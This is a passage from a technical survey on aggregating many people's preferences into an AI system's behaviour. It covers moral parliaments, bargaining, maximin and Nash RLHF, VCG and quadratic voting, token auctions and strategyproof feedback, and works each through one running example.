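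Bostrom (2009) suggested a parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. To stop a theory with 51 per cent of the seats from deciding everything, he had delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the parliament takes the option with the most votes. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the model a metaphor and admitted that it was under-determined.

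In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea into a general framework in which existing approaches to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different rules. They favour a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates make no deals, this is equivalent to random dictatorship with moral theories in place of people.

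Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, objected that the parliament was too underspecified for anyone to tell how it would behave in the cases that matter, and used bargaining theory to make it precise. The Nash solution needs no common scale for the theories, but it has the same weakness as in the two-answer case. If a person has only two possible acts, it cannot take into account that the choice matters far more under one theory than under the other.

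The running example shows how much the rules matter. Treat the three groups as moral theories with probabilities of 45, 35 and 20 per cent:

- If delegates vote for their favourites and the most votes win, the parliament chooses A.
- If an option needs a majority and delegates can make deals, the other two theories have 55 per cent of the seats and can shut A out.
- Under proportional chances voting, the result is A 45 per cent, B 35 per cent and C 20 per cent. No deal on this question alone can improve on that for all three theories.
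- Under the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero, the result is A 45 per cent and B 55 per cent.

Bargaining achieves more when the parliament faces several questions. Suppose two equally probable theories disagree about two questions. One theory's delegates value winning the first question at 9 and the second at 1, and the other theory's delegates have the reverse values. If a coin toss settles each question, each side expects a total of 5. If each side concedes the question it values less, both get 9. The Nash solution picks this trade, and delegates under proportional chances voting would agree to it too. There is more room for such trades across the many different questions an AI system answers than within a single contested prompt.

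### Parties with different beliefs

The example assumed that everyone agrees about what each policy will do, but people who share an AI system may also disagree about facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two countries deciding whether to build one powerful system together. If they cannot agree on its policy, each may build its own and cut back on safety work to finish first. Critch asked which policies are Pareto optimal when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

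*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the answer with a cake. A robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27.

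No fixed weighted sum of their values can produce that policy. If Alice's weight is below one third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake, and above two thirds, Alice gets it all. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these actions, but Critch and Russell proved that no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

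A Pareto-optimal policy has to change the weights as the system makes observations. If party j starts with weight wⱼ, its weight later on is proportional to

wⱼ · Pⱼ(observations so far, given the system's actions)

where Pⱼ is the probability that party j's beliefs gave to those observations. The system also uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that party. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and lowers Bob's to 0.1. Giving her the cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

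The proof starts from the fact that the system can choose between policies at random at the outset, so the achievable pairs of expected values form a convex set. Any Pareto-optimal point of that set maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations. Maximising that sum is the same as planning for a single imaginary world in which a hidden coin toss decides whether Alice's or Bob's view is correct. A planner in that world updates the probability of each view as evidence comes in, which produces the shifting weights. If the parties have the same beliefs, the observations are equally likely for both and the weights stay fixed, which gives Harsanyi's sum again.

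The policy is in effect a bet, and it appeals to both parties only because at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, the bet gives Alice and Bob 30 in total, while splitting the cake gives them 40. A developer who trusts the parties' beliefs less than their preferences would have reason to split the cake. The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Critch and Russell add that the policy works only if the parties keep to it after the bet is settled, when the loser may want to switch the system off. The parties must still bargain over the starting weights.

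### Maximin and Nash objectives in RLHF

In 2024, researchers began to apply these standards to RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, infers groups of annotators with similar preferences and trains the policy to serve the worst-off group. Zhong and colleagues studied the maximin and Nash objectives.

Fitted rewards do not contain all the information needed to compute these objectives. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to all of one group's scores fits the data equally well. Under maximin, that group would then look so well off that its preferences might not affect the policy. The gaps between scores are also hard to interpret, because a group gets larger gaps if its members answer more consistently, whether or not they care more. A developer has to choose a baseline, such as the starting policy, and a way of making the groups' scales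 comparable.

Later work dealt with this in two ways. *Policy Aggregation* uses only each person's ranking of policies, while Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the numerical values and limit how much anyone can lose.

### Measuring policies by volume

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) studied a system that acts over many steps. Everyone agrees on how its actions change the world, but each person has a different reward function. Watching someone act can reveal which policy she considers best, but not the scale of her rewards, so Alamdari and colleagues looked for rules that do not depend on the scale. They note that maximising Nash welfare does not meet this requirement, which is true of the plain product of values because it changes if someone adds a constant to hers. The Nash bargaining solution avoids the problem by measuring gains from a disagreement point.

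Ranking every policy is impractical because there are too many. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. A person's expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so the policies she likes less than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. The share of the polytope's volume on that side replaces the number of options ranked below the given policy. For a single question with three answers, the polytope is a triangle of all possible lotteries over the answers.

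A policy is *q-quantile fair* if everyone likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass always achieves a q of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. This follows from Branko Grünbaum's proof that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least that share of its volume on each side. No higher q can be guaranteed for every problem. But the centre of mass doesn't depend on people's preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues search for the policy with the highest q, using linear programming to check whether any policy achieves a given value.

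In the running example, the A-supporters and the B-supporters prefer an equal chance of each answer to 55 per cent of all lotteries, but the C-supporters prefer it to only 45 per cent. The best lottery gives A a 29.5 per cent chance, B 29.6 per cent and C 40.9 per cent, and every group prefers it to 51.6 per cent of all lotteries. Multiplying the A-supporters' values by ten does not change this result.

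The *proportional veto core*, by contrast, takes group sizes into account. A group with x per cent of the people can veto about x per cent of the policies. More exactly, it can block a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some set that makes up more than 100 − x per cent of the policies by volume. The core consists of the policies that no group can block, and it is never empty if the rule allows a small margin of error. An algorithm can find a policy in the core by letting each person in turn remove her least favourite share of what is left, then choosing the remaining policy with the highest total value.

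In the example, the 45 A-supporters can block any lottery if they prefer more than 55 per cent of all lotteries to it. They can therefore block the lottery that always gives B, which maximises the sum, and the one that always gives C, which is a maximal lottery. The B-supporters can block the maximin lottery, because they prefer 71 per cent of all lotteries to it and their threshold is 65 per cent. No group can block the Nash lottery.

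Using volumes is a problem for language models because the volume depends on the number of paraphrases. Suppose someone adds a second wording of A that everyone values the same as the original. Random lotteries then give A more often, in one wording or the other, so A-supporters need a higher expected value to reach the same quantile. The fairest lottery by this standard now gives the two versions of A about 50 per cent together, up from 29.5, and gives B 21 per cent and C 29 per cent. Such a copy doesn't affect the sum, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or maximin. To use volumes, the developer would first have to decide which answers count as different, as with the weighted reward fit.

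Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules in a simulation with five warehouses, where the system could inspect at most one warehouse per step to prevent incidents. In one setting, ten simulated people each cared about a random selection of warehouses, with rewards on random scales. The researchers put everyone's results on a common scale from worst possible to best possible and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well.

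| Rule | Gini, ten people | Gini, five people with one warehouse each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.202 | 0.439 |
| Maximin | 0.213 | 0.286 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.103 | 0.023 |
| Highest quantile | 0.063 | 0.019 |

Maximizing the sum of rewards nearly ignored one person. Maximin did poorly even by its own criterion, the outcome for the worst-off person, because it compared raw rewards and so favoured people whose scale made their losses look large. The random scales put both rules at a disadvantage by design. The experiment did not include the Nash bargaining or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which, like volumes, do not depend on scale, so it does not show that volumes work better than bargaining.

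Each rule took less than ten minutes to compute for 243 situations, six actions and ten people, after the researchers drew 500,000 random policies to estimate the volumes. Alamdari and colleagues say they would need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations or actions. A language model that writes free text is far beyond that size, so for now the method suits short lists of answers or small planning problems.

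### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues study models that choose between two given answers. They assume that each person's values follow a linear reward, as described earlier. For a question z, let α_z be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let θₙ be person n's weights on those features. Person n values the first answer more than the second by α_z · θₙ, the sum of each feature difference times its weight. A model with weights θ chooses the first answer with probability σ(α_z · θ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

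The model's *impact* is a single list of numbers, averaged over the questions it will face:

ψ = average of α_z · (σ(α_z · θ) − ½)

Person n's welfare, compared with tossing a coin on every question, is then θₙ · ψ. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's weights but is linear in its impact. The possible impacts form a convex polytope, so finding the model with the highest total welfare becomes a linear programme. Some set of model weights produces the best impact or comes as close to it as desired.

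This makes it easy to add conditions. For example, a developer can require that nobody's welfare fall below a floor bₙ by adding the constraint θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for each person. The solution also maximises a sum that gives extra weight to the people whom the floor protects.

Suppose the only question in the running example is whether to give A or B. Maximising the sum means giving B every time, which leaves each A-supporter 2 worse off than a coin toss would. With a floor of −1, the model gives B 75 per cent of the time. Each A-supporter then effectively counts 2.5 times, and the total gain over a coin toss falls from 135 to 67.5. With a floor of 0, the model has to toss a coin, because favouring either answer harms someone. Strict floors are therefore more useful when there are many questions and people can lose on some and gain on others.

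Setting the floor as high as possible for everyone at once gives the maximin solution. A floor can also be a fraction of the most each person could gain, for instance so that no one loses more than 5 per cent of that amount. Such floors do not depend on the scale of anyone's values and resemble the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with coin tosses as the disagreement point.

In the same framework, if a model trained with ordinary RLHF answers at the fitted probabilities and gets the same mix of questions as in training, everyone's expected welfare is the same as if the developer followed the choice of a random annotator on each question. The equivalence no longer holds once further training makes the model favour the higher-scoring answer more strongly.

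Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their methods to human choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset and described answers by 15 features. The sum, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors removed the largest losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

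Random dictatorship's losses ranged from 16 per cent of the highest possible total for kidney patients to 42 per cent for trolley problems. It lost more where people disagreed more about which option was better. Its worst case has no limit, because many people with weak preferences can outvote a few with very strong ones.

These floors protect people only as well as the fitted weights describe their preferences. Each person's weights correctly predicted 74.5 per cent of their held-out choices for the language-model answers, but only 60.1 per cent for the trolley problems, where guessing would get 50. Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how much each person's participation affected everyone else, separately on two random halves of the data. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39 for the language-model answers and 0.08 for the trolley problems. A developer could therefore meet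 every floor according to the fitted weights while still harming people whose preferences the features miss, and some of the people who seem hard to protect without making others worse off may just have badly estimated weights.

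## Payments, vote budgets and truthful reports

When a rule counts how strongly people feel, they have a reason to exaggerate, as the A-supporters in the running example do under total value. Economists' usual remedy is to make people give up something for influence, either money or part of a limited budget of votes, so that anyone who claims to care more also gives up more.

### Exaggeration in ordinary feedback

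Annotators can exaggerate even when they only choose between two answers. Under the standard fit, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, so an annotator can overstate her preference by choosing more consistently than she honestly would. Suppose she slightly prefers one answer and would honestly choose it 60 per cent of the time. Labelling as though the gap in value were twice as large would raise that to 69 per cent, and labelling as though it were three times as large would raise it to 77 per cent.

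Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this kind of exaggeration nearly always benefits the annotator when a developer pools everyone's noisy labels. The trained model's impact is then a weighted average of the impacts that each annotator's labels would produce on their own. An annotator who overstates a preference pulls this average towards her own side. She has no best report, because she can always do slightly better by exaggerating slightly more.

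### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

The best-known way to remove this incentive is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism (Vickrey, 1961; Clarke, 1971; Groves, 1973). It picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person the loss her participation causes everyone else. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, call this loss her externality.

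Let vᵢ(x) be person i's true value for option x, measured in money, and let rᵢ(x) be the value she reports. The mechanism picks the option x* with the highest sum of reports. Person i then pays

pᵢ = max over x of [ Σ rⱼ(x) ] − Σ rⱼ(x*)

where both sums run over everyone except i. The first term is the most the others could have had without her, and the second is what they get with her.

To see why honesty is her best strategy, subtract the payment from her true value:

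vᵢ(x*) − pᵢ = [ vᵢ(x*) + Σ rⱼ(x*) ] − max over x of [ Σ rⱼ(x) ]

Her report cannot change the last term, which depends only on the others, and it affects the bracket only by changing which option wins. If she reports her true values, the mechanism chooses the option that maximises the bracket, so no other report can give her more. This holds even if the others are dishonest, but it assumes that a person's benefit is her value minus what she pays, which economists call quasi-linear utility.

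Suppose each group in the running example sends one delegate, who reports the group's total values in money.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-supporters' delegate | 180 | 0 | 45 |
| B-supporters' delegate | 0 | 350 | 70 |
| C-supporters' delegate | 0 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 180 | 450 | 235 |
| Total without the A-supporters | 0 | 450 | 190 |
| Total without the B-supporters | 180 | 100 | 165 |
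| Total without the C-supporters | 180 | 350 | 115 |

B wins with 450. Without the B-supporters, A would have won and the other two groups would have had a combined 180. With B they have 100, so the B-supporters' delegate pays 180 − 100 = 80. B would still have won if either one of the other groups had been absent, so their delegates pay nothing.

If the A-supporters' delegate now triples the values she reports, A wins with 540, but she has to pay 450 for an answer worth 180 to her group. If the B-supporters' delegate understates how much her group values B, she still pays 80 as long as B wins, because the charge depends only on the other reports. If she claims that B is worth less than 135, C wins instead. She then pays only 15, but her group's net value falls from 270 to 55.

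### What the payments cost

The B-supporters' payment of 80 has to leave the group. If the developer divided it equally among the three delegates, the A-supporters' delegate could gain by reporting that A is worth 400 rather than 180. B would still win, but the B-supporters' payment would rise to 300 and the C-supporters would have to pay 50, so the A-supporters' delegate would receive a refund of about 117 instead of about 27. A refund preserves the incentive to report truthfully only if the recipient's report cannot change it. If the developer keeps the money, it earns more when its users disagree more.

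Colluding delegates can do much better than honest ones. The C-supporters' delegate could report that B is worth 200 to her group rather than 100. B would then win even without the B-supporters, so their payment would fall from 80 to zero, and the two delegates could share the savings. The A-supporters and the C-supporters, who both prefer C to B, could collude to change the winner. If both delegates report that C is worth 400 to their group, C wins, and it would still win if either of them withdrew, so neither pays anything. The total true value falls from 450 to 235.

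Giving each of the hundred people a separate report does not solve the problem. If everyone reports honestly, no single person changes the result, so nobody pays. But if two A-supporters each claim to value A at 300, A wins and its supporters pay nothing, because either claim would have been enough on its own. VCG is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups, which is a serious weakness if one company runs many people's proxies or one person can register several accounts.

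Measuring values in money also gives rich people more influence. Suppose the A-supporters care as much as before but have enough money to pay three times as much for A. Their delegate can then truthfully report 540 for A, so A wins and she pays 450. VCG removes the incentive to misreport a value in money, but it cannot show whether two people who each report 540 would benefit equally.

### Quadratic voting

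Quadratic voting is a simpler way to charge for influence. People buy votes on a question, and the total price rises with the square of the number they buy. If one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and eight cost 64. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed the method for choices between two options.

Suppose v votes cost c·v², and a person believes that each vote she buys has a chance p of changing the result. If the difference in value between the two options is u for her, she expects to gain

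p·u·v − c·v²

This is highest when the last vote costs as much as it is expected to bring in, which gives

v = p·u / (2c)

If p is the same for everyone, each person's number of votes is proportional to u. The side with more votes therefore has more total value at stake.

Other pricing rules do not have this property. If every vote cost the same, anyone whose p·u was above the price would buy as many votes as she could afford, and everyone else would buy none. If the total price rose with the cube of the number of votes, someone who cared eight times as much would buy only about 2.8 times as many votes.

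In the running example, 65 people prefer C to B, and 35 prefer B to C. The A-supporters value C at 1 and B at 0, and the C-supporters value C at 6 and B at 5, so each of the 65 has 1 at stake. Each B-supporter values B at 10 and C at 2, so she has 8 at stake. If the price leads people to buy one vote for each unit of value at stake, B beats C by 280 votes to 65. Each B-supporter buys eight times as many votes as anyone else and pays 64 times as much.

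The most fragile assumption behind this result concerns people's beliefs about p. If the 65 C-supporters think a vote is five times as likely to matter as the B-supporters think it is, they buy five votes each and C wins by 325 to 280. Someone who is sure of the result buys no votes, however much she cares. Unlike VCG, quadratic voting therefore works well only if people have roughly similar expectations about each other.

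The method also requires the organiser to know who is voting. A B-supporter who splits her eight votes among eight fake accounts pays 8 instead of 64. Friends can also reduce what they pay by buying votes for each other. Refunds cause less trouble than under VCG. If the organiser returns the money to the hundred people in equal shares, only one per cent of each person's payment comes back to her, so the refund hardly affects how many votes she buys.

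### Budgets of votes instead of money

Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits prevents rich people from buying more influence. The credits have no use outside the vote, so people need several questions to spend them on. Suppose each voter has 100 credits for two questions, and buying n votes on a question takes n² credits. If a voter has 4 units at stake on the first question and 3 on the second, and her votes are equally likely to matter on both, she does best to buy 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which uses 64 + 36 = 100 credits.

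Someone with 40 and 30 at stake would buy the same votes. Credits measure only how much a person cares about one question relative to another. This avoids having to put everyone on one scale, but it also gives a person who cares deeply about every question no more influence than one who hardly cares about any.

Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, work the same way without the quadratic price. Each person gets a fixed number of votes to spread over a series of decisions, and each decision goes to the side with more votes. Suppose the first question is B against C. On a second question, the 65 people who prefer C to B and the people who prefer B want opposite answers, but the C-supporters have 8 each at stake and the B-supporters have 1.

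With one vote per person on each question, the 65 win both questions, and the winners' stakes add up to 65 + 520 = 585. If everyone can save a vote from one question for the other, the B-supporters put both votes on the first question and the 65 put both on the second. Each side then wins the question it cares about more, and the total rises to 280 + 520 = 800.

The gain depends on the majority not coordinating. The 65 have 130 votes, so they could win both questions by putting 71 on the first, where the B-supporters have 70, and the remaining 59 on the second, where the B-supporters have none. The best way to use storable votes depends on what others do, which makes the game hard to solve. In laboratory experiments, Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey found that people did not play the theoretical equilibrium, but they did put more votes on decisions they cared about more, and the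 groups came close to the predicted total value. These were small committees making simple decisions, so the results may not hold for a public deciding how an assistant should behave.

### Keeping accounts over time

Perpetual voting is for a series of decisions where nobody knows the later ones in advance. It gives more weight to people who have often lost earlier votes. In one simple version, everyone gets one credit per round. The answer whose supporters hold the most credits wins, and those supporters together spend 100 credits.

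Suppose the hundred people face similar questions repeatedly, and each backs her group's favourite. A wins the first round with 45 credits, which leaves its supporters 55 credits in debt. B wins the second round, C the third, A the fourth and B the fifth. After twenty rounds A has won nine times, B seven and C four. Random dictatorship gives the same proportions on average, but this method reaches them without randomness.

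People can cheat this rule by free-riding. Suppose everyone likes the same answer in the first round. If everyone is honest, each person pays one credit and they start the next round with equal balances. If the B-supporters instead pretend to dislike the popular answer, it still wins, but the other 65 people pay the full 100 credits. In the next round the B-supporters hold 70 credits against 21 for the A-supporters, so B wins instead of A. Martin Lackner, Jan Maly and Oliviero Nardi showed that voters can gain by free-riding under almost all rules in two large families that try to spread satisfaction evenly. The exception is the rule that maximises total support on each question separately, which does nothing for a permanent minority.

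Another approach is to choose all the answers together so as to maximise the product of people's total values, as in Nash bargaining. Vincent Conitzer, Rupert Freeman and Nisarg Shah proved that, with n people, if any one person may change one decision in her favour, she gets at least 1/n of the most she could get. This guarantee is useful when a few parties settle many questions, but with a hundred people it falls to one per cent of each person's maximum.

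An assistant answers far more questions than anyone could vote on, so proxies would have to spend the credits. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a separate question. A developer who splits one topic into ten prompts can make people spend ten times as many credits to defend the same view.

### Auctions over a model's words

Most work on payments for language models comes from advertising, where the parties already pay for influence and value it in money. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the token auction. A language model writes text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. In the auction, each party has its own model and makes a bid. The system combines the models' probabilities, draws a token and repeats until the text is complete.

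One way to combine the probabilities is to average them, weighted by the bids. In an example from Duetting and Zuo (2025), *Mechanism design for large language models*, the phrase "Mechanism Design for" can continue with either "Large" or "Generative". Three bidders, with bids of 1, 2 and 2, give "Large" probabilities of 0.8, 1 and 0. Its weighted average probability is therefore (1 · 0.8 + 2 · 1 + 2 · 0) / 5, or 56 per cent.

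| Party | Its model's probability of "Large" | Bid | Average second-price payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0% | 2 | 0.31 |

The last column uses the payment rule of Dütting and colleagues, which adapts the second-price auction. In that auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The payment here can be worked out as if the system drew a random number before reading party 1's bid. In 50 draws out of 100, it would write "Large" even if party 1 bid nothing, so party 1 pays nothing. In 44 draws, it writes "Generative" despite party 1's bid. In the remaining six, the bid changes the word, and party 1 pays the smallest bid that would have changed it, about 0.46 on average.

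In general, if s(b) is the total probability of the tokens that a party wants more of when it bids b, its average payment is

b · s(b) − ∫ s(t) dt, with t running from 0 to b

Raising a bid slightly from b buys a little more probability at a price of b per unit. A party whose benefit is proportional to its probability s should therefore raise its bid until the bid equals the value it places on a unit of probability, whatever the others bid.

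This works only if a higher bid always moves the result towards the party's own model. The weighted average has this property, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities does not. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, two models both give one token a probability of 0.5 but disagree about the other two tokens. With equal bids, the logarithmic average gives the first token 0.56, even though both parties want 0.5.

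The payment rule also assumes that each party submits its real model. Suppose party 1 instead submits a model that always writes "Large" and lowers its bid to 0.55. The probability of "Large" stays at 56 per cent, but party 1's average payment falls from 0.028 to 0.016. Duetting and Zuo consider the assumption realistic because a model encodes preferences in a way that is hard to manipulate. The assumption is reasonable for a finished advertising model but less so for a proxy, because the proxy's owner can choose what to train it on.

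Soumalias and colleagues object that the token auction is easy to manipulate once parties may misreport their models. They also point out that a party can pay for a whole sentence and then lose the auction for the next word, which might be its own brand name or a "not" that reverses the meaning. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, lets parties value complete replies instead. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes a number of candidate replies.
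2. Each party reports how much it values each candidate.
3. The system draws one candidate at random, with higher chances for those that have a high total value and that the ordinary assistant would be likely to give.

Plain VCG requires finding the best of all possible replies, which is too hard to compute. Its proof fails if the system uses a reply that is only good, because a party might then lie to steer the search towards something better. MOSAIC instead uses a payment formula due to Jean-Charles Rochet, which keeps it strategyproof however few candidates the system samples. Sampling more candidates brings the result closer to the ideal distribution. Because the reply is drawn at random, a party may still pay more than the reply is worth to it, but in the experiments parties gained on average.

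Some newer mechanisms again work on smaller units of text. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) studies truthful auctions that run separately for each segment of a reply. *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mechanism in which honesty is the best strategy after every token, even for a party that waits to see how the text begins. Each party reports how much it values the possible continuations, and the system updates each party's probability of winning as the text grows. If two parties start with equal chances and the next token has a probability of 0.6 under the first party's preferred policy and 0.2 under the second's, the first party's chance of winning rises to 75 per cent.

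This mechanism comes within τ · ln n of the best possible welfare, where n is the number of parties and τ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the ordinary assistant. However, it counts only the winner's value. That suits an advertisement for one company, but an assistant's answer affects everyone who reads it. In the running example, the mechanism would not count the 100 that B is also worth to the C-supporters.

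Another option is to train the auction itself. *LLM-Auction* (2025) fine-tunes a model to insert advertisements according to the bids and charges a first-price payment, but it meets the incentive conditions only approximately. Designers of such systems usually measure a party's regret, the most it could gain by lying. In the running example, the A-supporters' delegate has a regret of 180 under total value without payments and 0 under VCG. An and Du warn that a search for profitable lies can miss the best ones, so a learned mechanism may look truthful in training but still reward lies that the search missed.

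### Charging for influence on fine-tuning

Payments are also plausible when several organisations share the cost of one model. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the hypothetical example of hospitals in one city that have different specialisations. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider trains the policy to maximise the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

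Each group's rewards must lie on a common scale, for instance with a maximum of 1 and nothing below 0. Groups therefore cannot triple their numbers, but they can still exaggerate by making their preferences look more extreme. If a group's rewards are not all equal and the lowest is above 0, the group always gains by reporting a lower reward for its least favourite answer. Sun and colleagues also show that, under common forms of the penalty, a group usually gains by lying when its lowest reward is already 0.

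On this scale, the A-supporters in the running example value A at 1, C at 0.25 and B at 0. The totals, weighted by group size, are 45 for A, 51.7 for B and 38.3 for C. Suppose the starting policy gives the three answers equally often and the penalty strength is 10, so training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(total/10).

| A-supporters' report for C | A | B | C | True value to the group | VCG payment | Net |
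|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (honest) | 28.9% | 56.3% | 14.7% | 14.67 | 9.80 | 4.87 |
| 0 | 32.1% | 62.6% | 5.3% | 15.05 | 10.63 | 4.42 |

If the A-supporters pretend not to care about C, they get A more often and gain 0.38 in total. Under VCG payments, the lie also raises what they pay by 0.83, so it is unprofitable. The payment is calculated as if the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point were another participant, so a group also pays for the movement it causes.

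The same payment removes the incentive to overstate a group's size. Sun and colleagues proved that it stays approximately truthful when the reported rewards contain errors, and their experiments with language models found that groups benefited from lying only when the payment was absent. But it has the other weaknesses of VCG. If the provider measures values in money, a hospital with a larger budget can truthfully report larger values. If the provider fixes the scale instead, the payments no longer correspond to what the groups would be willing to pay.

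### Honest feedback without payments

Charging annotators for influence is unrealistic in most RLHF, since developers normally pay them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore asked how much welfare is lost by ensuring truthful reports without using payments. They studied the case where rewards are linear and the developer wants to maximise average welfare.

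One of their examples has two annotators and two features. The first annotator cares only about feature one and the second only about feature two. Answer a scores ½ on both features, while answer b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. With honest reports, a wins by 1 to ¾. If the first annotator pretends to dislike feature two as much as the second annotator likes it, their weights on it cancel, and b wins by ¾ to ½. The first annotator then gets ¾ instead of ½, while the true total falls from 1 to ¾. In the worst case, one strategic annotator, however many others there are, can make the policy almost worthless by overstating her view on a feature that nobody really cares about.

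Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that any strategyproof method for k annotators can fall to 1/k of the best possible welfare. For example, suppose a hundred people each have a personal favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and they share a second choice worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship, the main truthful rule without money, picks one person's favourite and produces a total value of 1, when the shared second choice would have produced 99.

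This is a worst case over all possible preferences, and ordinary losses can be much smaller. In the running example, random dictatorship reaches 285.5 out of 450, or 63 per cent. But the theorem shows that the loss remains even if the developer knows every report perfectly, so more data cannot fix it.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem by assuming that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method fits a separate set of feature weights for each annotator and takes the median weight for each feature across annotators. To allow for estimation errors, it then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

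With perfect estimates, this is a majority vote on each feature. The policy is as funny as possible if the median weight on humour is positive, and as serious as possible if it is negative. Nobody gains by lying in a vote between two options, and exaggerating has no effect because a larger number on the same side of the median doesn't move it. With limited data, an annotator can still gain a little from lying, but the upper bound on that gain halves each time the number of comparisons per person quadruples.

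The method's welfare guarantee depends on the median being close to the average. Suppose 55 annotators give humour a weight of 1 and the other 45 give it −10. The median is 1, so the policy is funny, even though the average weight is −3.95 and humour therefore lowers total welfare. As in a majority vote, the strength of the minority's preference has no effect. The method also does not cover a choice between A, B and C on a single prompt, because their probabilities must add up to one, so the policy cannot set them independently.

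A mechanism can also reward honesty with future influence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform collects feedback from the same workers over many rounds, and a mechanism counts as truthful if honest workers end up with more influence or pay than they would by lying. An earlier method by Hao and Duan, which Kleine Buening and colleagues discuss, shifts weight towards the annotator who proves most accurate. This makes sense when one label is correct, but when people disagree about values, someone has to decide whose view counts as accurate.

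### Whether language-model agents report truthfully

Even a strategyproof mechanism helps only if participants recognise that honesty is their best strategy. In laboratory experiments, people often miss this because they distrust the mechanism or find it too complicated. A language model acting as someone's proxy might do better.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested language-model agents in markets that match each participant with one partner or place, such as a job, a high school or a nursery. One mechanism was deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to their favourite place first, each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. Under this mechanism, an applicant cannot gain by misreporting her ranking.

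The agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. But their honesty did not consistently depend on whether it was their best strategy. They were more truthful than people even under a variant of deferred acceptance that gives applicants better results overall but is not strategyproof. Top trading cycles, in which participants exchange places in closed loops, is strategyproof, but the agents were not always more honest under it than under that variant.

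Hoshino and colleagues conclude that matching theory is a useful but incomplete guide to such markets. The agents' honesty may come partly from a tendency to follow instructions literally. If so, it could make even manipulable rules work better than theory predicts. But it could also disappear when someone instructs or trains an agent to get the best result, as it did when reinforcement-learning voters learned to manipulate multi-winner elections. Matching markets are also quite different from a vote on an assistant's behaviour, because each agent in a matching market cares only about its own match.

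## Choosing a set of statements that represents the group

The mechanisms so far give one answer to each prompt, even when a lottery picks it. A group can instead choose several statements, principles or models together, so that a minority keeps a share of the result rather than losing outright. The group must then decide how large a subgroup has to be to have a claim to part of the set.

### Justified representation

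Haris Aziz and five co-authors answered this question in 2017 for elections that fill several seats, with each person approving of some options and not others. Suppose there are n people and k places in the set. The set satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least n/k people all approve of the same option, at least one of them approves of something in the set. This condition entitles a large enough group to some representation in the set, whereas the proportional veto core lets a group block outcomes.

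Suppose each of the hundred people in the running example approves only of her favourite answer. In a set of three, the threshold is 33.3, so any 34 people who approve of the same answer have a claim to a place in the set. The set must include A, which has 45 supporters, and B, which has 35. It need not include C, which has 20, so the third place could go to a second wording of A. In a set of two, the threshold is 50, so A's 45 supporters have no claim, even though they are the largest group.

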